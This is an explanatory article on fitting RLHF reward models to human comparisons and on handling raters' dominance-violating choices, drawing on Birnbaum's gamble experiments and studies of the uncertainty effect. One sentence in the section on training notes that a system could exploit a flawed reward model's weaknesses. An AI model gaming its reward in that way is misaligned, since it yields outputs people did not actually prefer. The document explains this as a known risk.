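# Handling dominance-violating human choices when learning reward models from comparisons

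## Reward models, lotteries and what it means to violate dominance

A reward model is a function that gives each option a number meant to measure how good the option is. Developers fit the function to choices that people, called raters, make between pairs of options, and then train an AI system to produce whatever scores well. Raters rarely explain their choices, so the method has to assume that they tend to choose the option that is better for them, or better by their own standards. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which companies train language models on people's judgments of the models' answers.

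For most pairs, a single choice can't show whether that assumption holds. A rater who prefers the shorter of two poems may like short poems. But in some pairs, one option is worse under any reasonable valuation of its outcomes, and people sometimes choose it anyway. In certain experiments, most do. Some people also value a gamble below its worst prize. A developer who finds such choices in the training data has to decide what they are evidence of.

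### How developers fit a reward model

Reward models learn from a list of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one the rater preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer. Developers collect these comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

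To turn comparisons into scores, developers need a rule that links the scores of two options to the chance that a rater picks one of them. The standard rule, the Bradley-Terry model, dates from 1952. With a rationality parameter β included, it also goes by the name of the Boltzmann model:

P(A over B) = σ(β · (r(A) − r(B))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and σ, the sigmoid function, converts any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the rater picks A 50% of the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the rater picks A 73% of the time when β is 1 and 88% of the time when β is 2. At β = 0 the rater picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the option with the higher reward approaches 100%. The log-odds of choosing A over B equal β times the difference in reward.

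Fitting means searching for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. For each comparison, the training program computes a loss of −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's and β is set to 1. The loss is 0.31 when the gap is 1 in favour of the chosen response and 1.31 when it is 1 against, so reducing the loss moves the scores towards what raters chose. When 100 raters judge the same pair and 70 choose A, the best-fitting gap is log(70/30), about 0.85. Lambert, in *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling*, derives this loss step by step and describes the usual reward model, a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the procedure with the binary logit model of choice, and adds that pooling many raters' comparisons does not recover a neutral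 "human preference". Pooling gives each response one score, which depends on who judged which pairs.

Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. Choices alone also can't separate β from the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) sets out formally. Developers therefore lose nothing by fixing β at 1, as long as it is the same for all raters and comparisons. The parameter becomes useful when reliability differs between raters or between comparisons. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), for instance, estimates a separate β for each rater together with the rewards, and allows negative values, which describe a rater who tends to pick the worse option.

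Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the Boltzmann formula as the least committal description of a person's choices if all we assume is that they get within some margin of the best reward on average. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* derives the same formula from axioms about choice, but a central axiom, on how irrelevant alternatives may affect a choice, does not force the formula when there are only two options, which is the usual case in RLHF. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes one alternative, in which the rater follows the formula in 90% of cases and answers completely at random in the rest.

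Both versions treat error as noise. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a fixed β cannot represent systematic bias. With noise alone, a rater picks the worse option less than half the time, however small the difference between the two, but bias can lead most raters who see the same pair to pick the worse option nearly every time.

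Once the reward model is ready it stands in for the raters. The system under training writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the system to maximise

average reward − τ · (divergence from the reference system)

where the reference is usually the same system before this stage of training, and τ sets how heavily the divergence counts. Liu and colleagues give the reason for the penalty: the reward model is imperfect, and a system free to drift would exploit its weaknesses. The penalty limits how far any error can carry the system, but it applies equally to errors and to real preferences. If the reward model scores an inferior kind of response too high, training will tend to make that kind of response more common.

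### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery is an option that yields one of several outcomes with stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives this example, called lottery A here: $100 with probability 0.5, $200 with probability 0.2 and $300 with probability 0.3. Each outcome with its probability is a branch. The outcomes need not be money. A patient who compares two treatments by their chances of cure, partial recovery and failure is also comparing lotteries.

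Expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice under risk, values a lottery in two steps. A utility function u gives each outcome a number that represents how much the person values it; the lottery's value is then the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

For someone whose utility is the number of dollars, lottery A is worth 0.5 · 100 + 0.2 · 200 + 0.3 · 300 = 180. For someone whose utility is the square root of the dollars, it is worth about 13.02, the same as a sure payment of roughly $170. Neither person is making a mistake. The second is risk-averse, meaning they would accept less than the average payout in exchange for certainty.

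The Boltzmann model extends to lotteries in the same way. Jeon and colleagues let an option be a probability distribution over outcomes and give it the average reward of those outcomes, so r takes the place of u. This assumes that the rater judges the option itself, not the outcome drawn from it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that the common practice of scoring clips of behaviour by their total reward can favour a poor decision with a lucky result, such as buying a lottery ticket that wins. They suspect that people can judge by either the quality of the decision or its result, and that training or interface design can push them towards one or the other. A rater who has seen the draw and prefers the luckier result has not violated dominance, because dominance concerns the chances before the draw.

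### Dominance and internality

Lottery A pays $100 with probability 0.5, $200 with probability 0.2 and $300 with probability 0.3. Lottery B pays the same amounts with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Both always pay at least $100 and have a 0.5 chance of paying at least $200, but A is more likely to pay $300. A therefore dominates B, because it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every outcome level and a higher chance for at least one. This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance, and a dominance violation is a choice of the dominated option, here B.

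The interest of the relation is that A's advantage does not depend on taste. Subtract the two expected utilities and almost everything cancels:

EU(A) − EU(B) = 0.1 · (u($300) − u($200))

This is positive for anyone who likes $300 better than $200, whether they are cautious or reckless, rich or poor. The same thing happens with any dominated pair. If the possible outcomes, from worst to best, are x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, then

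EU(A) − EU(B) = Σₖ [P_A(at least xₖ) − P_B(at least xₖ)] · [u(xₖ) − u(xₖ₋₁)], for k = 1 to n

Dominance makes every first bracket zero or positive, with at least one positive. Preferring more to less makes every second bracket positive, so the sum is positive.

MIT's *Stochastic Dominance*, a chapter of lecture notes in microeconomic theory, proves the general result and its converse, that if A does not dominate B, some utility function that never falls as money rises ranks B strictly higher. For example, given a choice between $100 for certain and an even chance of $300 or nothing, someone who needs $100 for the last train home should take the sure money, but someone who needs $300 for rent should gamble. Neither option dominates, so an observer who doesn't know what the person needs can't call either choice wrong. When one option does dominate, the observer can call choosing the other wrong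 without knowing the person's needs, which makes such pairs unusually useful for testing raters.

Internality is the related requirement that a person value a lottery at no less than its worst outcome and no more than its best, whatever the alternative. Lottery A must therefore be worth between $100 and $300. Someone willing to sell a ticket for $90 violates internality, since the ticket cannot pay less than $100. Expected utility satisfies internality because a weighted average always lies within the range of the numbers being averaged. Gneezy, List and Wu (2006), in *The Uncertainty Effect*, observe that most other models of risky choice impose the same requirement, and then report cases in which people's valuations violate it. Internality and dominance overlap when a rater chooses between a lottery and a sure payment equal to its worst outcome. Lottery A dominates a sure $100, so a rater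 who takes the $100 violates dominance.

### Why risk aversion and the Allais paradox are different

A developer can easily mistake risk aversion for error and end up correcting raters' tastes. A person with square-root utility prefers a sure $100 to an even chance of $300 or nothing, giving up $50 on average. This is ordinary risk aversion, and neither option dominates the other. Economists also use a weaker relation, second-order stochastic dominance, for pairs that every risk-averse person would rank the same way, but a choice against it may show only that the rater enjoys risk.

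The Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, is a harder case because it does conflict with expected utility theory. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function allows both, because the first choice implies that 0.11 · u($1m) is greater than 0.10 · u($5m) + 0.01 · u($0), and the second implies the reverse. The pattern breaks the independence axiom, under which mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, should not change which one a person prefers.

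However, neither choice includes a dominated option. In the first, the gamble gives a better chance of $5 million (10% against none) but a worse chance of at least $1 million (99% against 100%). In the second, the option that can pay $5 million again gives a worse chance of at least $1 million (10% against 11%). Each option is defensible on its own, but the combination of choices conflicts with expected utility theory. *Non-Expected Utility Theory* recounts that early attempts to explain Allais-type choices, including the first version of prospect theory, awkwardly implied that people would select some gambles with lower payoffs than others on offer. Economists then built models, most notably John Quiggin's rank-dependent expected utility, that fit the Allais pattern without that implication. A rater can thus reject the independence axiom and still have no reason to choose lottery B over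 lottery A.

### Dominance between written answers

Most raters in RLHF compare pieces of writing, which do not come with lists of prizes and probabilities, but dominance has a looser analogue for them. Suppose reviewers score two answers to a medical question from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The first gets 5, 4 and 4, and the second gets 3, 4 and 4. The first dominates the second by quality because it is at least as good on every rated quality and better on one. A rater who prefers the second has made a choice that looks like a dominance violation.

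The inference is weaker, though, mainly because an unlisted quality may explain the choice. The second answer may be kinder or easier to read on a phone. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists what a single reward has to compress: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface they used. Even the choice in the PRISM pair could have such an explanation. "Jacob Zuma" is the wrong answer, but it is also shorter, and a rater who cared only about brevity would have picked it. Lotteries can have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most authors define an outcome to include everything about the person's situation that matters to them, and a dollar amount may leave something out. But there is far less room for a hidden reason when the prizes are small amounts of cash.

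Rating more qualities closes some of the gaps but leaves fewer pairs to test. If qualities varied independently and never tied, one answer would lead on all of three qualities in a quarter of pairs, and on all of ten in about one pair in 500. Real qualities tend to go together, so the decline would be less steep. People also disagree about whether more of some qualities is better. Nearly everyone prefers more accuracy, but only some prefer more length or formality, so counting these as improvements makes the comparison depend on taste, which dominance was supposed to avoid. Reviewers' scores are also human judgments, whereas the experimenter sets a lottery's probabilities.

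The analogue is easiest to defend when something other than opinion determines which answer is correct. Lambert describes preference pairs that contain a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and others in which a program checks whether the answer obeyed an instruction, such as writing only in lower case. Horter and colleagues use the Linda problem, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about a woman with a history of social activism and judge which is more probable, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The same choice would not necessarily be a mistake if raters were asked which sentence they liked better.

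### The responses open to a designer

One response is to reword the question, since the rater may have misread the options. Ahler and Sood (2023), in *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?*, tried this by adding a phrase telling people that they were guaranteed at least the worse prize. If the choices have already been collected, the designer can filter them by removing or down-weighting suspect choices or raters before fitting the reward model. Horter and colleagues do a version of this by lowering β for comparisons that probably reflect a bias. A more ambitious response is to model explicitly how raters' choices depart from their values, and to fit that model together with the reward. These three responses all assume that the rater has values which the choice failed to express. The remaining option is to defer to the rater and treat the choice as valid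 evidence of what they want, even though it violates dominance. Deferring has some philosophical support from the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels constructivism, which holds that a person's preferences define their utility function and that there is no further fact about their values for a choice to misrepresent.

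## Experiments in which most people choose the dominated gamble

Lottery A's dominance over lottery B is easy to see because both offer the same prizes and A gives a better chance of the top one. In 1997 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum published a method for constructing pairs of gambles in which the dominance is just as certain but much harder to notice. He predicted that most people would choose the dominated gamble, and they have done so in repeated experiments.

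### The recipe

Start with a gamble that has two outcomes, such as $96 with probability 0.90 and $12 with probability 0.10. Call it G0. To make a slightly better gamble, split the lower branch into two branches of 0.05 each and raise one of the prizes from $12 to $14. To make a slightly worse gamble, go back to G0, split the upper branch into 0.85 and 0.05, and lower the prize on the small piece from $96 to $90. The results are:

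- **G+**: $96 with probability 0.90, $14 with probability 0.05, $12 with probability 0.05
- **G−**: $96 with probability 0.85, $90 with probability 0.05, $12 with probability 0.10

G+ improves on G0 and G− is worse than G0, so G+ must dominate G−. Adding up the chances confirms it:

| Chance of winning at least | $12 | $14 | $90 | $96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G+ | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| G− | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

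G+ gives a higher chance than G− of winning at least $14 and at least $96, and the same chance of winning at least $12 and at least $90. Its advantage in expected utility is 0.05 · (u($14) − u($12)) + 0.05 · (u($96) − u($90)). The average payout is $87.70 for G+ and $87.30 for G−, so choosing G− costs only 40 cents on average.

Dominance becomes easier to see if each gamble is a box of 20 tickets and the descriptions line up:

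| Tickets | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G+ pays | $96 | $96 | $14 | $12 |
| G− pays | $96 | $90 | $12 | $12 |

This is the split form of the pair. The gambles are unchanged, but equal prizes are listed on separate branches so that each branch of G+ matches a branch of G− with the same probability. Each G+ branch pays at least as much as its match. The original description, which merges equal prizes into one branch, is the combined form.

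Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, gave 100 undergraduates four pairs made from the recipe, mixed in with 130 other choices. In combined form, 73% chose G− over G+, and the average over the four pairs was 70%, which random error alone could not produce. In 1986, Tversky and Kahneman had found that 58% of 124 people chose a dominated gamble, a result that is statistically hard to distinguish from chance.

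The students did not seem indifferent, either. Birnbaum and Navarrete asked how much they would pay to have the gamble they had chosen instead of the other one. The average was $7.98 in favour of the dominated gamble, counting offers for the dominant gamble as negative. Of the 100 students, 41 chose the dominated gamble all four times, compared with the 6 or so expected if everyone had guessed.

### Teaching people to see the dominance

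An obvious remedy is to show people the split form and let them discover that it describes the same gambles. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025) tested this in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, after disagreeing over how well it would work. They recruited 1,309 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed 1,072 after excluding duplicate internet addresses and the fastest and slowest 5% of responses in each group.

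Of the people who saw G+ and G− in combined form, with prizes in pounds, 68% chose G−, the dominated gamble. Another group saw a similar pair with a top prize of £98, and 71% chose the dominated one. In a group that saw G+ and G− in split form, only 18% chose G−.

Everyone who had seen a combined form then did a training exercise. An animation switched between the two forms, with lines appearing and fading to show where branches split and merged. Participants had to toggle at least six times and were instructed to compare the gambles ticket by ticket. Right afterwards, they chose between G+ and G− in combined form. Violations fell from 68% to 55% among people who had trained on that pair, and from 71% to 63% among those who had trained on the other pair. Overall, violations fell by 11 percentage points, as 166 people stopped violating dominance and 92 started.

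People's choices during the exercise help to explain why it had so little lasting effect. Of the 687 people trained, 177 chose the dominated gamble beforehand, chose correctly during the exercise, and then returned to the dominated gamble. Many people apparently could see the dominance when shown the split form but did not reconstruct it themselves a moment later.

In a second experiment, with 1,998 people from the recruitment site Prolific, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tested several other explanations for the high violation rates and the weak effect of training. Practice alone did not explain the improvement, because violations fell from 70% to 59% in a trained group but went from 65% to 66% in a comparable control group that waited 20 seconds instead of training. People were also not merely sticking to an earlier answer, because a group that trained before making any choice still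 violated dominance 56% of the time.

Careless slips explain little of it. To separate slips from settled preferences, the researchers asked the same question twice. If a share p of people really prefer the dominated gamble, and everyone gives the unintended answer with probability e, then

P(choosing the dominated gamble twice) = p · (1 − e)² + (1 − p) · e²

and the share of people who change their answer is 2e(1 − e). Fitting both quantities to the control group gave p = 0.72 and e = 0.14 for G+ and G−. In the trained group p was 0.63. Training had changed some people's preferences, but after correction for slips a clear majority still preferred G−.

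People might also choose G− while knowing that it is worse, perhaps to avoid regret. To test this, the researchers also asked one group which gamble was "more likely to yield a better outcome". Before training, 294 of the 305 people who preferred G− also named G− here. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues conclude that people do not violate dominance knowingly. This evidence is limited because about half of the same group got the question wrong for another pair, in which the gamble more likely to win had the lower average payout. Some of them may have read the question as "which is better overall" and simply repeated their preference. Even so, hardly anyone who preferred G− named the other gamble, as a knowing violator would be expected to do.

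Another group could answer "I am indifferent". Only 17 of 401 people did so before training, and 74% still chose G−.

### Why merging and splitting matter

Three principles together guarantee a choice of G+ over G−. Raising one prize, with everything else fixed, makes a gamble better. Splitting a branch in two, or merging branches with equal prizes, makes no difference. Preferences are transitive, so a person who prefers G+ to G0 and G0 to G− also prefers G+ to G−. Splitting the $12 branch of G0 in half and raising the prize on one half to $14 gives G+, so G+ is better than G0. By the same reasoning, G0 is better than G−. Anyone who systematically prefers G− to G+ therefore violates at least one of the three principles.

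Most people do respect the first, since the large majority choose correctly when the gambles are in split form and differ only in their prizes. In *Risky Decision Making*, Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would violate transitivity by preferring G+ to G0 and G0 to G−, but G− to G+. They gave 100 people each half of the recipe as a separate choice. After correcting for random errors, they estimated that 8% of people had this pattern in the first round of choices, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and that nobody had it in the last. Errors were already common on the halves, where people in the first round chose the worse gamble in 32% of choices between G+ and G0 and about 60% of choices between G0 and G−. Splitting the upper branch evidently causes more of the errors.

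The remaining possibility is that people violate the principle that merging and splitting branches make no difference. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tested this directly by asking 401 people to compare G+ with its split form, in which $96 appears on two branches instead of one. The two are the same gamble, but before training only 132 people said they were indifferent, while 214 preferred the split form and 55 preferred the combined form.

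People probably choose G− because they weigh the branches as listed, and give two branches more weight than one branch with the same total probability. G+ lists one large prize and two small ones, while G− lists two large prizes and one small one. Splitting a bad outcome therefore makes a gamble look worse, even when one of the pieces has improved, and splitting a good outcome makes it look better. Birnbaum's transfer of attention exchange (TAX) model expresses this idea mathematically.

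Expected utility theory cannot produce the pattern, because 0.05 · u($12) + 0.05 · u($12) is the same number as 0.10 · u($12). Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, is more permissive. It lets people distort probabilities, and so can explain the Allais paradox. But it applies the distortion, W, to the chance of winning at least a given amount, and that chance doesn't depend on how many branches the description uses. The difference in value between the two gambles is

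V(G+) − V(G−) = [W(0.95) − W(0.90)] · [u($14) − u($12)] + [W(0.90) − W(0.85)] · [u($96) − u($90)]

W rises with probability and u rises with money, so both terms are positive whatever the exact shape of either function. Birnbaum and Navarrete report that, with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, G+ is worth $70.27 and G− is worth $69.73 under the theory. Only random error can then explain a choice of G−.

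### Which displays help

If people violate dominance because they fail to add up branches, displaying the probabilities more clearly might reduce violations. Birnbaum (2004), in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory in gambles*, tested several such displays on 3,440 people, often at colleagues' suggestion. Birnbaum, Johnson and Longbottom (2008), in *Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory with graphical displays of probability*, added histograms and vertical lists of tickets, which two of the three authors were confident would reduce violations. The table gives the percentage of choices that violated dominance, averaged over two pairs of gambles made from the recipe.

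| Display | Combined form | Split form |
|---|---|---|
| Text, worst prize first | 60 | 10 |
| Text, best prize first | 63 | 11 |
| Pie charts | 65 | 10 |
| Number of tickets for each prize | 69 | 10 |
| All 20 tickets listed in rows | 61 | 13 |
| All 20 tickets in rows, at most ten to a row | 53 | 14 |
| Coloured marbles | 74 | 16 |
| Chance of winning each amount or more | 83 | 16 |
| Histograms | 74 | 14 |
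| All 20 tickets in vertical columns | 84 | 14 |

In every display, the violation rate was at least 50% when the branches were combined, and splitting them reduced it to 16% or less. The combined form produced this many violations even with ticket lists, where a person could compare the gambles without any arithmetic by crossing out the tickets that appear in both and looking at the few that remain. Stating the chance of winning each amount or more gives exactly the figures needed to check dominance, yet it produced more violations (83%) than ordinary text did in a control group (62%).

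Birnbaum used the marbles to test whether matching colours lead people to violate dominance, and found that they made almost no difference. With the branches in combined form, 74.6% of people violated dominance when the colours matched and 74.1% when they didn't. Tversky and Kahneman had thought that matching colours explained their own result, because they made it seem that the same event, such as drawing a green marble, paid more in the worse gamble. But their two versions of the problem differed in how they split the branches as well as in the colours, whereas Birnbaum varied the two separately.

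Larger rewards do not seem to reduce violations much. Birnbaum cites an earlier experiment in which students with no chance of a prize violated dominance about as often as students with a 1 in 15 chance of playing a gamble for up to $220.

Birnbaum, Johnson and Longbottom recommend the split form to anyone who wants people's choices to respect dominance, but it does not make people follow expected utility theory in general. When the researchers split the branches in a version of the Allais paradox, the usual pattern of choices reversed instead of disappearing.

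### Hidden and obvious dominance

Dominance still affects people's choices. Birnbaum and Navarrete's booklet also contained 12 pairs in which the gambles were identical except that one offered a higher prize on one branch, or a better chance of the better prize. Students chose the dominated gamble in 4% of these pairs, compared with 70% of the pairs made from the recipe.

Between these extremes, the violation rate depends on the gambles' probabilities and prizes. *A Comparison of Five Models that Predict Violations of First-Order Stochastic Dominance* (Birnbaum, 2005) reports seven studies with 1,802 people in which the rate varied systematically with the probabilities. Most people still chose the dominated gamble when the dominant one had the higher prize on two of its three branches, so they were not simply counting the branches on which each gamble did better. The 2016 experiment included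 a pair in which the dominant gamble had a much larger advantage, paying about $16 more on average, with a worst prize of $15 instead of $4. The violation rate for this pair was 39% in the first round, well below the rate for G+ and G− but far above the rate for obvious pairs. Violations also fell with repetition. The same people chose G− over G+ in 47% of cases in their last round, down from 64%, after an average of about 30 rounds of 40 choices and no training.

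Pairs like G+ and G− are probably rare outside the laboratory. Birnbaum generated random pairs of three-branch gambles. One gamble dominated the other in a third of the pairs, but the TAX model predicted a violation in fewer than 2 pairs in 10,000. A developer whose data includes pairs like G+ and G− can't use obvious pairs to identify the raters who will choose the dominated gamble. In the 1998 experiment, 68 of the 100 students made no mistakes on the 12 obvious pairs, but only 9 of the 100 avoided the dominated gamble in all four hidden pairs. So at least 59 students made no mistakes on the obvious pairs but chose the dominated gamble in at least one hidden pair.

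## Experiments in which a gamble is valued below its worst prize

Most people who choose G− over G+ fail to see which gamble is better. The uncertainty effect involves a much simpler lottery, with two prizes and roughly even odds, where people can plainly see that they will get at least the worse prize. Yet people who priced such lotteries have often offered less, on average, than other people offered for the worse prize alone. Researchers have replicated this result many times, but they have also eliminated it in some experiments, and they disagree about its cause. A developer needs to know the cause because the low price would be a mistake under some of the proposed explanations and a preference under others.

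### The original experiments

Gneezy and colleagues asked some people what they would pay for a $50 Barnes & Noble gift certificate, and others what they would pay for a lottery ticket with an equal chance of yielding that certificate or a $100 one. When the question was hypothetical, the average offers were $26.10 for the certificate and $16.12 for the lottery, and half of the lottery offers were $5 or less. When the experimenters carried out one in 20 participants' decisions with real money, the averages were about $38 and $28.

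The effect also appeared with sports cards, with payments due in a year and with time spent on a boring task. It appeared in choices too, as more people chose $25 in cash over the lottery than over the $50 certificate. Odds of 60:40 produced it as well, but more lopsided odds did not.

Gneezy and colleagues suggested that people start from the average face value of the prizes, here $75, and then subtract something for risk. Someone who subtracts enough will price the gamble below what they would pay for the $50 certificate, and won't notice because they never priced the certificate itself.

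### What a comparison between groups can show

Different people judged the lottery and the certificate, so it may be that no individual made a dominated choice. Someone who offered $16 for the lottery might have offered only $10 for the certificate.

The two sets of offers do, however, reveal something about how common the effect is. Suppose that 70% of the people who price the lottery offer $25 or less, but only 20% of those who price the certificate do. If chance alone decided who priced what, the groups should be alike, so about 70% of everyone would offer $25 or less for the lottery and 20% would offer that little for the certificate. At least 50% must then be people who would offer $25 or less for the lottery and more than $25 for the certificate. For any price x,

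share who would price the lottery below the certificate ≥ F_lottery(x) − F_certificate(x)

where F(x) is the share of a group that offers x or less. With an estimate of this kind, Simonsohn (2008), in *Direct-Risk-Aversion*, found that at least 62% of people would show the effect, and that the average price of a lottery was 66% of the price of its worse prize. The 62% describes what people would have said to two separate questions. It does not follow that 62% would turn down the lottery if they saw both options together.

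Doron Sonsino ran an online auction that comes closer to that situation. *How certain is the uncertainty effect?* (Rydval, Ortmann and colleagues, 2009) reports that his participants first bid for a luxury weekend, a gourmet dinner and a choice of wine or chocolates. They then bid for lotteries over pairs of these prizes while seeing their earlier bids. In almost 12% of cases they bid less for a lottery than for either of its prizes, and 27% of participants did so at least once. Some people therefore violate internality even when they can see their own bids for both prizes, but far fewer than the between-group comparisons suggest.

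### Dislike of uncertainty itself

Ordinary risk aversion can lower the value of a lottery towards that of its worst prize, but never below it. Simonsohn proposed that people also dislike not knowing what they will get, and value a lottery less for that reason, whatever its prizes are. He called this direct risk aversion, and formal models can represent it as a penalty for risk.

Simonsohn also tested two rival explanations. The first was that a $50 certificate might seem more attractive to people who have not heard about a $100 one. He had the comparison group price both certificates, and the effect remained. The second was that people had misunderstood the original instructions. When he tested comprehension, 79% or 92% of people passed, depending on the test. Rydval and colleagues point out that this second experiment did not measure what people would pay for the worse certificate, so it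 could not show both the effect and good comprehension in the same people.

Another possible explanation is that people expect to be disappointed if they win $50 after hoping for $100. *When Risk is Weird* (Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2016) used a $50 Walmart gift card and a $50 Target gift card as prizes, which leaves little room for disappointment. People offered an average of $39.37 for whichever card they valued less, while other people offered an average of $25.80 for a transaction that would give them one of the two cards at random.

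If people simply dislike uncertainty, the size of the effect should depend on how uncertain the prize is, not on how the experimenter describes it. Most of the later experiments changed the description.

### Misread instructions

The original ticket offered a 50% chance at a $50 certificate and a 50% chance at a $100 certificate. Ahler and Sood suspected that some people read this as two separate draws, both of which could lose. If the draws were independent, the chance of winning nothing would be one in four. A person who read the offer that way could price it below a $50 certificate without violating internality, because they thought they might win nothing.

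Rydval and colleagues tested the wording of the instructions on 64 students in Prague. Students who read the original instructions offered an average of 90% of the worse certificate's face value. Those who read that a coin toss would set the value of a gift certificate offered 111%. No comparison group priced the worse certificate, so the experiment shows that wording matters but not whether the original wording produced the effect.

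They then removed almost all of the verbal description. An experimenter put two gift certificates into a bag in front of the students, showed how the draw would work, and asked what they would pay to draw one. This reversed the original result. With real money, students offered 84% of the worse certificate's face value for a draw, while other students offered 63% for the worse certificate itself. The corresponding figures were 88% and 69% in a hypothetical version, and 79% and 48% in a version with payments due in a year.

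Rydval and colleagues do not conclude that misreading explains the difference, though it is an obvious explanation. Their certificates were valid for three months instead of two weeks, the students had handled them and heard the conditions of use, and the stakes were lower, at about $10 and $20 in the version with real money.

Other evidence on whether people misunderstand the lottery is mixed. Gideon Keren and Martijn Willemsen found that only 29–43% of people passed a comprehension test after reading a purely verbal description, compared with 69–87% when the description mentioned a coin flip or a spinner. The effect seemed to occur only among people who failed. But Mislavsky and Simonsohn report that the effect appears in a substantial share of participants when the same data are reanalyzed using the whole distribution of offers instead of the averages. Gneezy and colleagues also found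 the effect in their version with real stakes, which used a coin flip. Misreading probably accounts for part of the effect, and for more of it when the wording is poor.

### The word "lottery" and the fear of a bad deal

People may understand a lottery and still be put off by its name. In *Framing Influences Willingness to Pay but Not Willingness to Accept*, Yang, Vosgerau and Loewenstein let people bid on an item that was equally likely to be a $10 or a $20 Best Buy gift card. The average offer was $9.52 when the item was called a gift card and $5.68 when it was called a lottery ticket, even though the lottery description added that the ticket would pay one of the two cards "for sure". Five randomly chosen participants received $20 and would buy the item at a price the researchers kept secret if they had offered at least that much. The averages include only people who correctly identified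 $10 as the lowest prize, so confusion about the worst outcome can't explain the difference.

Yang and colleagues attribute the effect of the label to buyers' fear of a bad deal. Buyers overpay if they spend more than the worse prize is worth and then win that prize, so they focus on whatever looks bad about an offer, including a name that suggests risk. Sellers worry about selling too cheaply and have less reason to care about the name. The researchers tested this with a chance at a $50 or a $100 certificate. Buyers offered $42.64 when it was called a gift certificate and $25.60 when it was called a lottery ticket. Sellers, who imagined they already owned it, asked for $49.68 and $50.74 respectively. Raising the better prize from $100 to $200 hardly changed buyers' offers, but it raised sellers' average price from about $50 to $74.

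In another experiment, Yang and colleagues put six labels on both the lottery and a guaranteed $50 certificate. Labels that suggest risk, such as "raffle" and "gamble", lowered offers for the certificate too, even though it had no uncertainty to dislike. The uncertainty effect appeared only when the lottery had a risky label and the certificate did not. The minimum share of people who would have priced the lottery below the certificate was 34% to 58% with those mismatched labels, depending on the label, and 1% to 16% with matching labels.

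Most earlier studies that found the effect used mismatched labels, while most that did not find it used matching ones. Rydval and colleagues, who did not find it, also used matching labels, since their students priced gift certificates in both conditions. Their reversal may therefore be due as much to the matching labels as to better understanding.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge one result that labels do not explain. In an earlier experiment, people offered an average of $249 for a voucher for a coach-class flight. Other people offered an average of $181 for the same voucher during a promotion in which the airline would upgrade half of the buyers to first class. The words "voucher" and "promotion" suggest little risk, and the description made clear that the upgrade was a bonus.

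### Unexplained features

Mislavsky and Simonsohn noticed that the experiments made the purchase strange as well as uncertain. Buying a gift card is ordinary, but paying for a coin flip that determines which gift card you get is strange, and nobody explains why the seller would arrange it. They call a transaction weird if it has a feature with no apparent justification, and they suggest that buyers offer less for weird transactions because they suspect the seller knows something they don't.

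The researchers separated weirdness from risk by creating transactions that were weird but involved no risk. In one, people paid to open a locked box and take out a gift card whose label they could see. In another, they bought a token and exchanged it for a card of their choice. Across three experiments, people offered an average of $28.39 for these transactions and $25.60 for versions in which they did not know which card they would get. People who could buy a card outright offered nearly $40, so most of the fall in price occurred even without risk.

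The prizes in those experiments were worth the same, so there was little at stake in the uncertainty. A fourth experiment used Target cards worth $50 or $100:

| Transaction | $50 card for certain | $50 or $100 card, even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Bought outright | $43.50 | not tested |
| From a locked box | $29.44 | $25.23 |
| In exchange for a token | $31.64 | $37.23 |

Participants offered less for each risky transaction than for the $50 card bought outright, which is the uncertainty effect. Their offers for the risky transactions did not differ reliably from offers for a guaranteed $50 card obtained in the same odd way.

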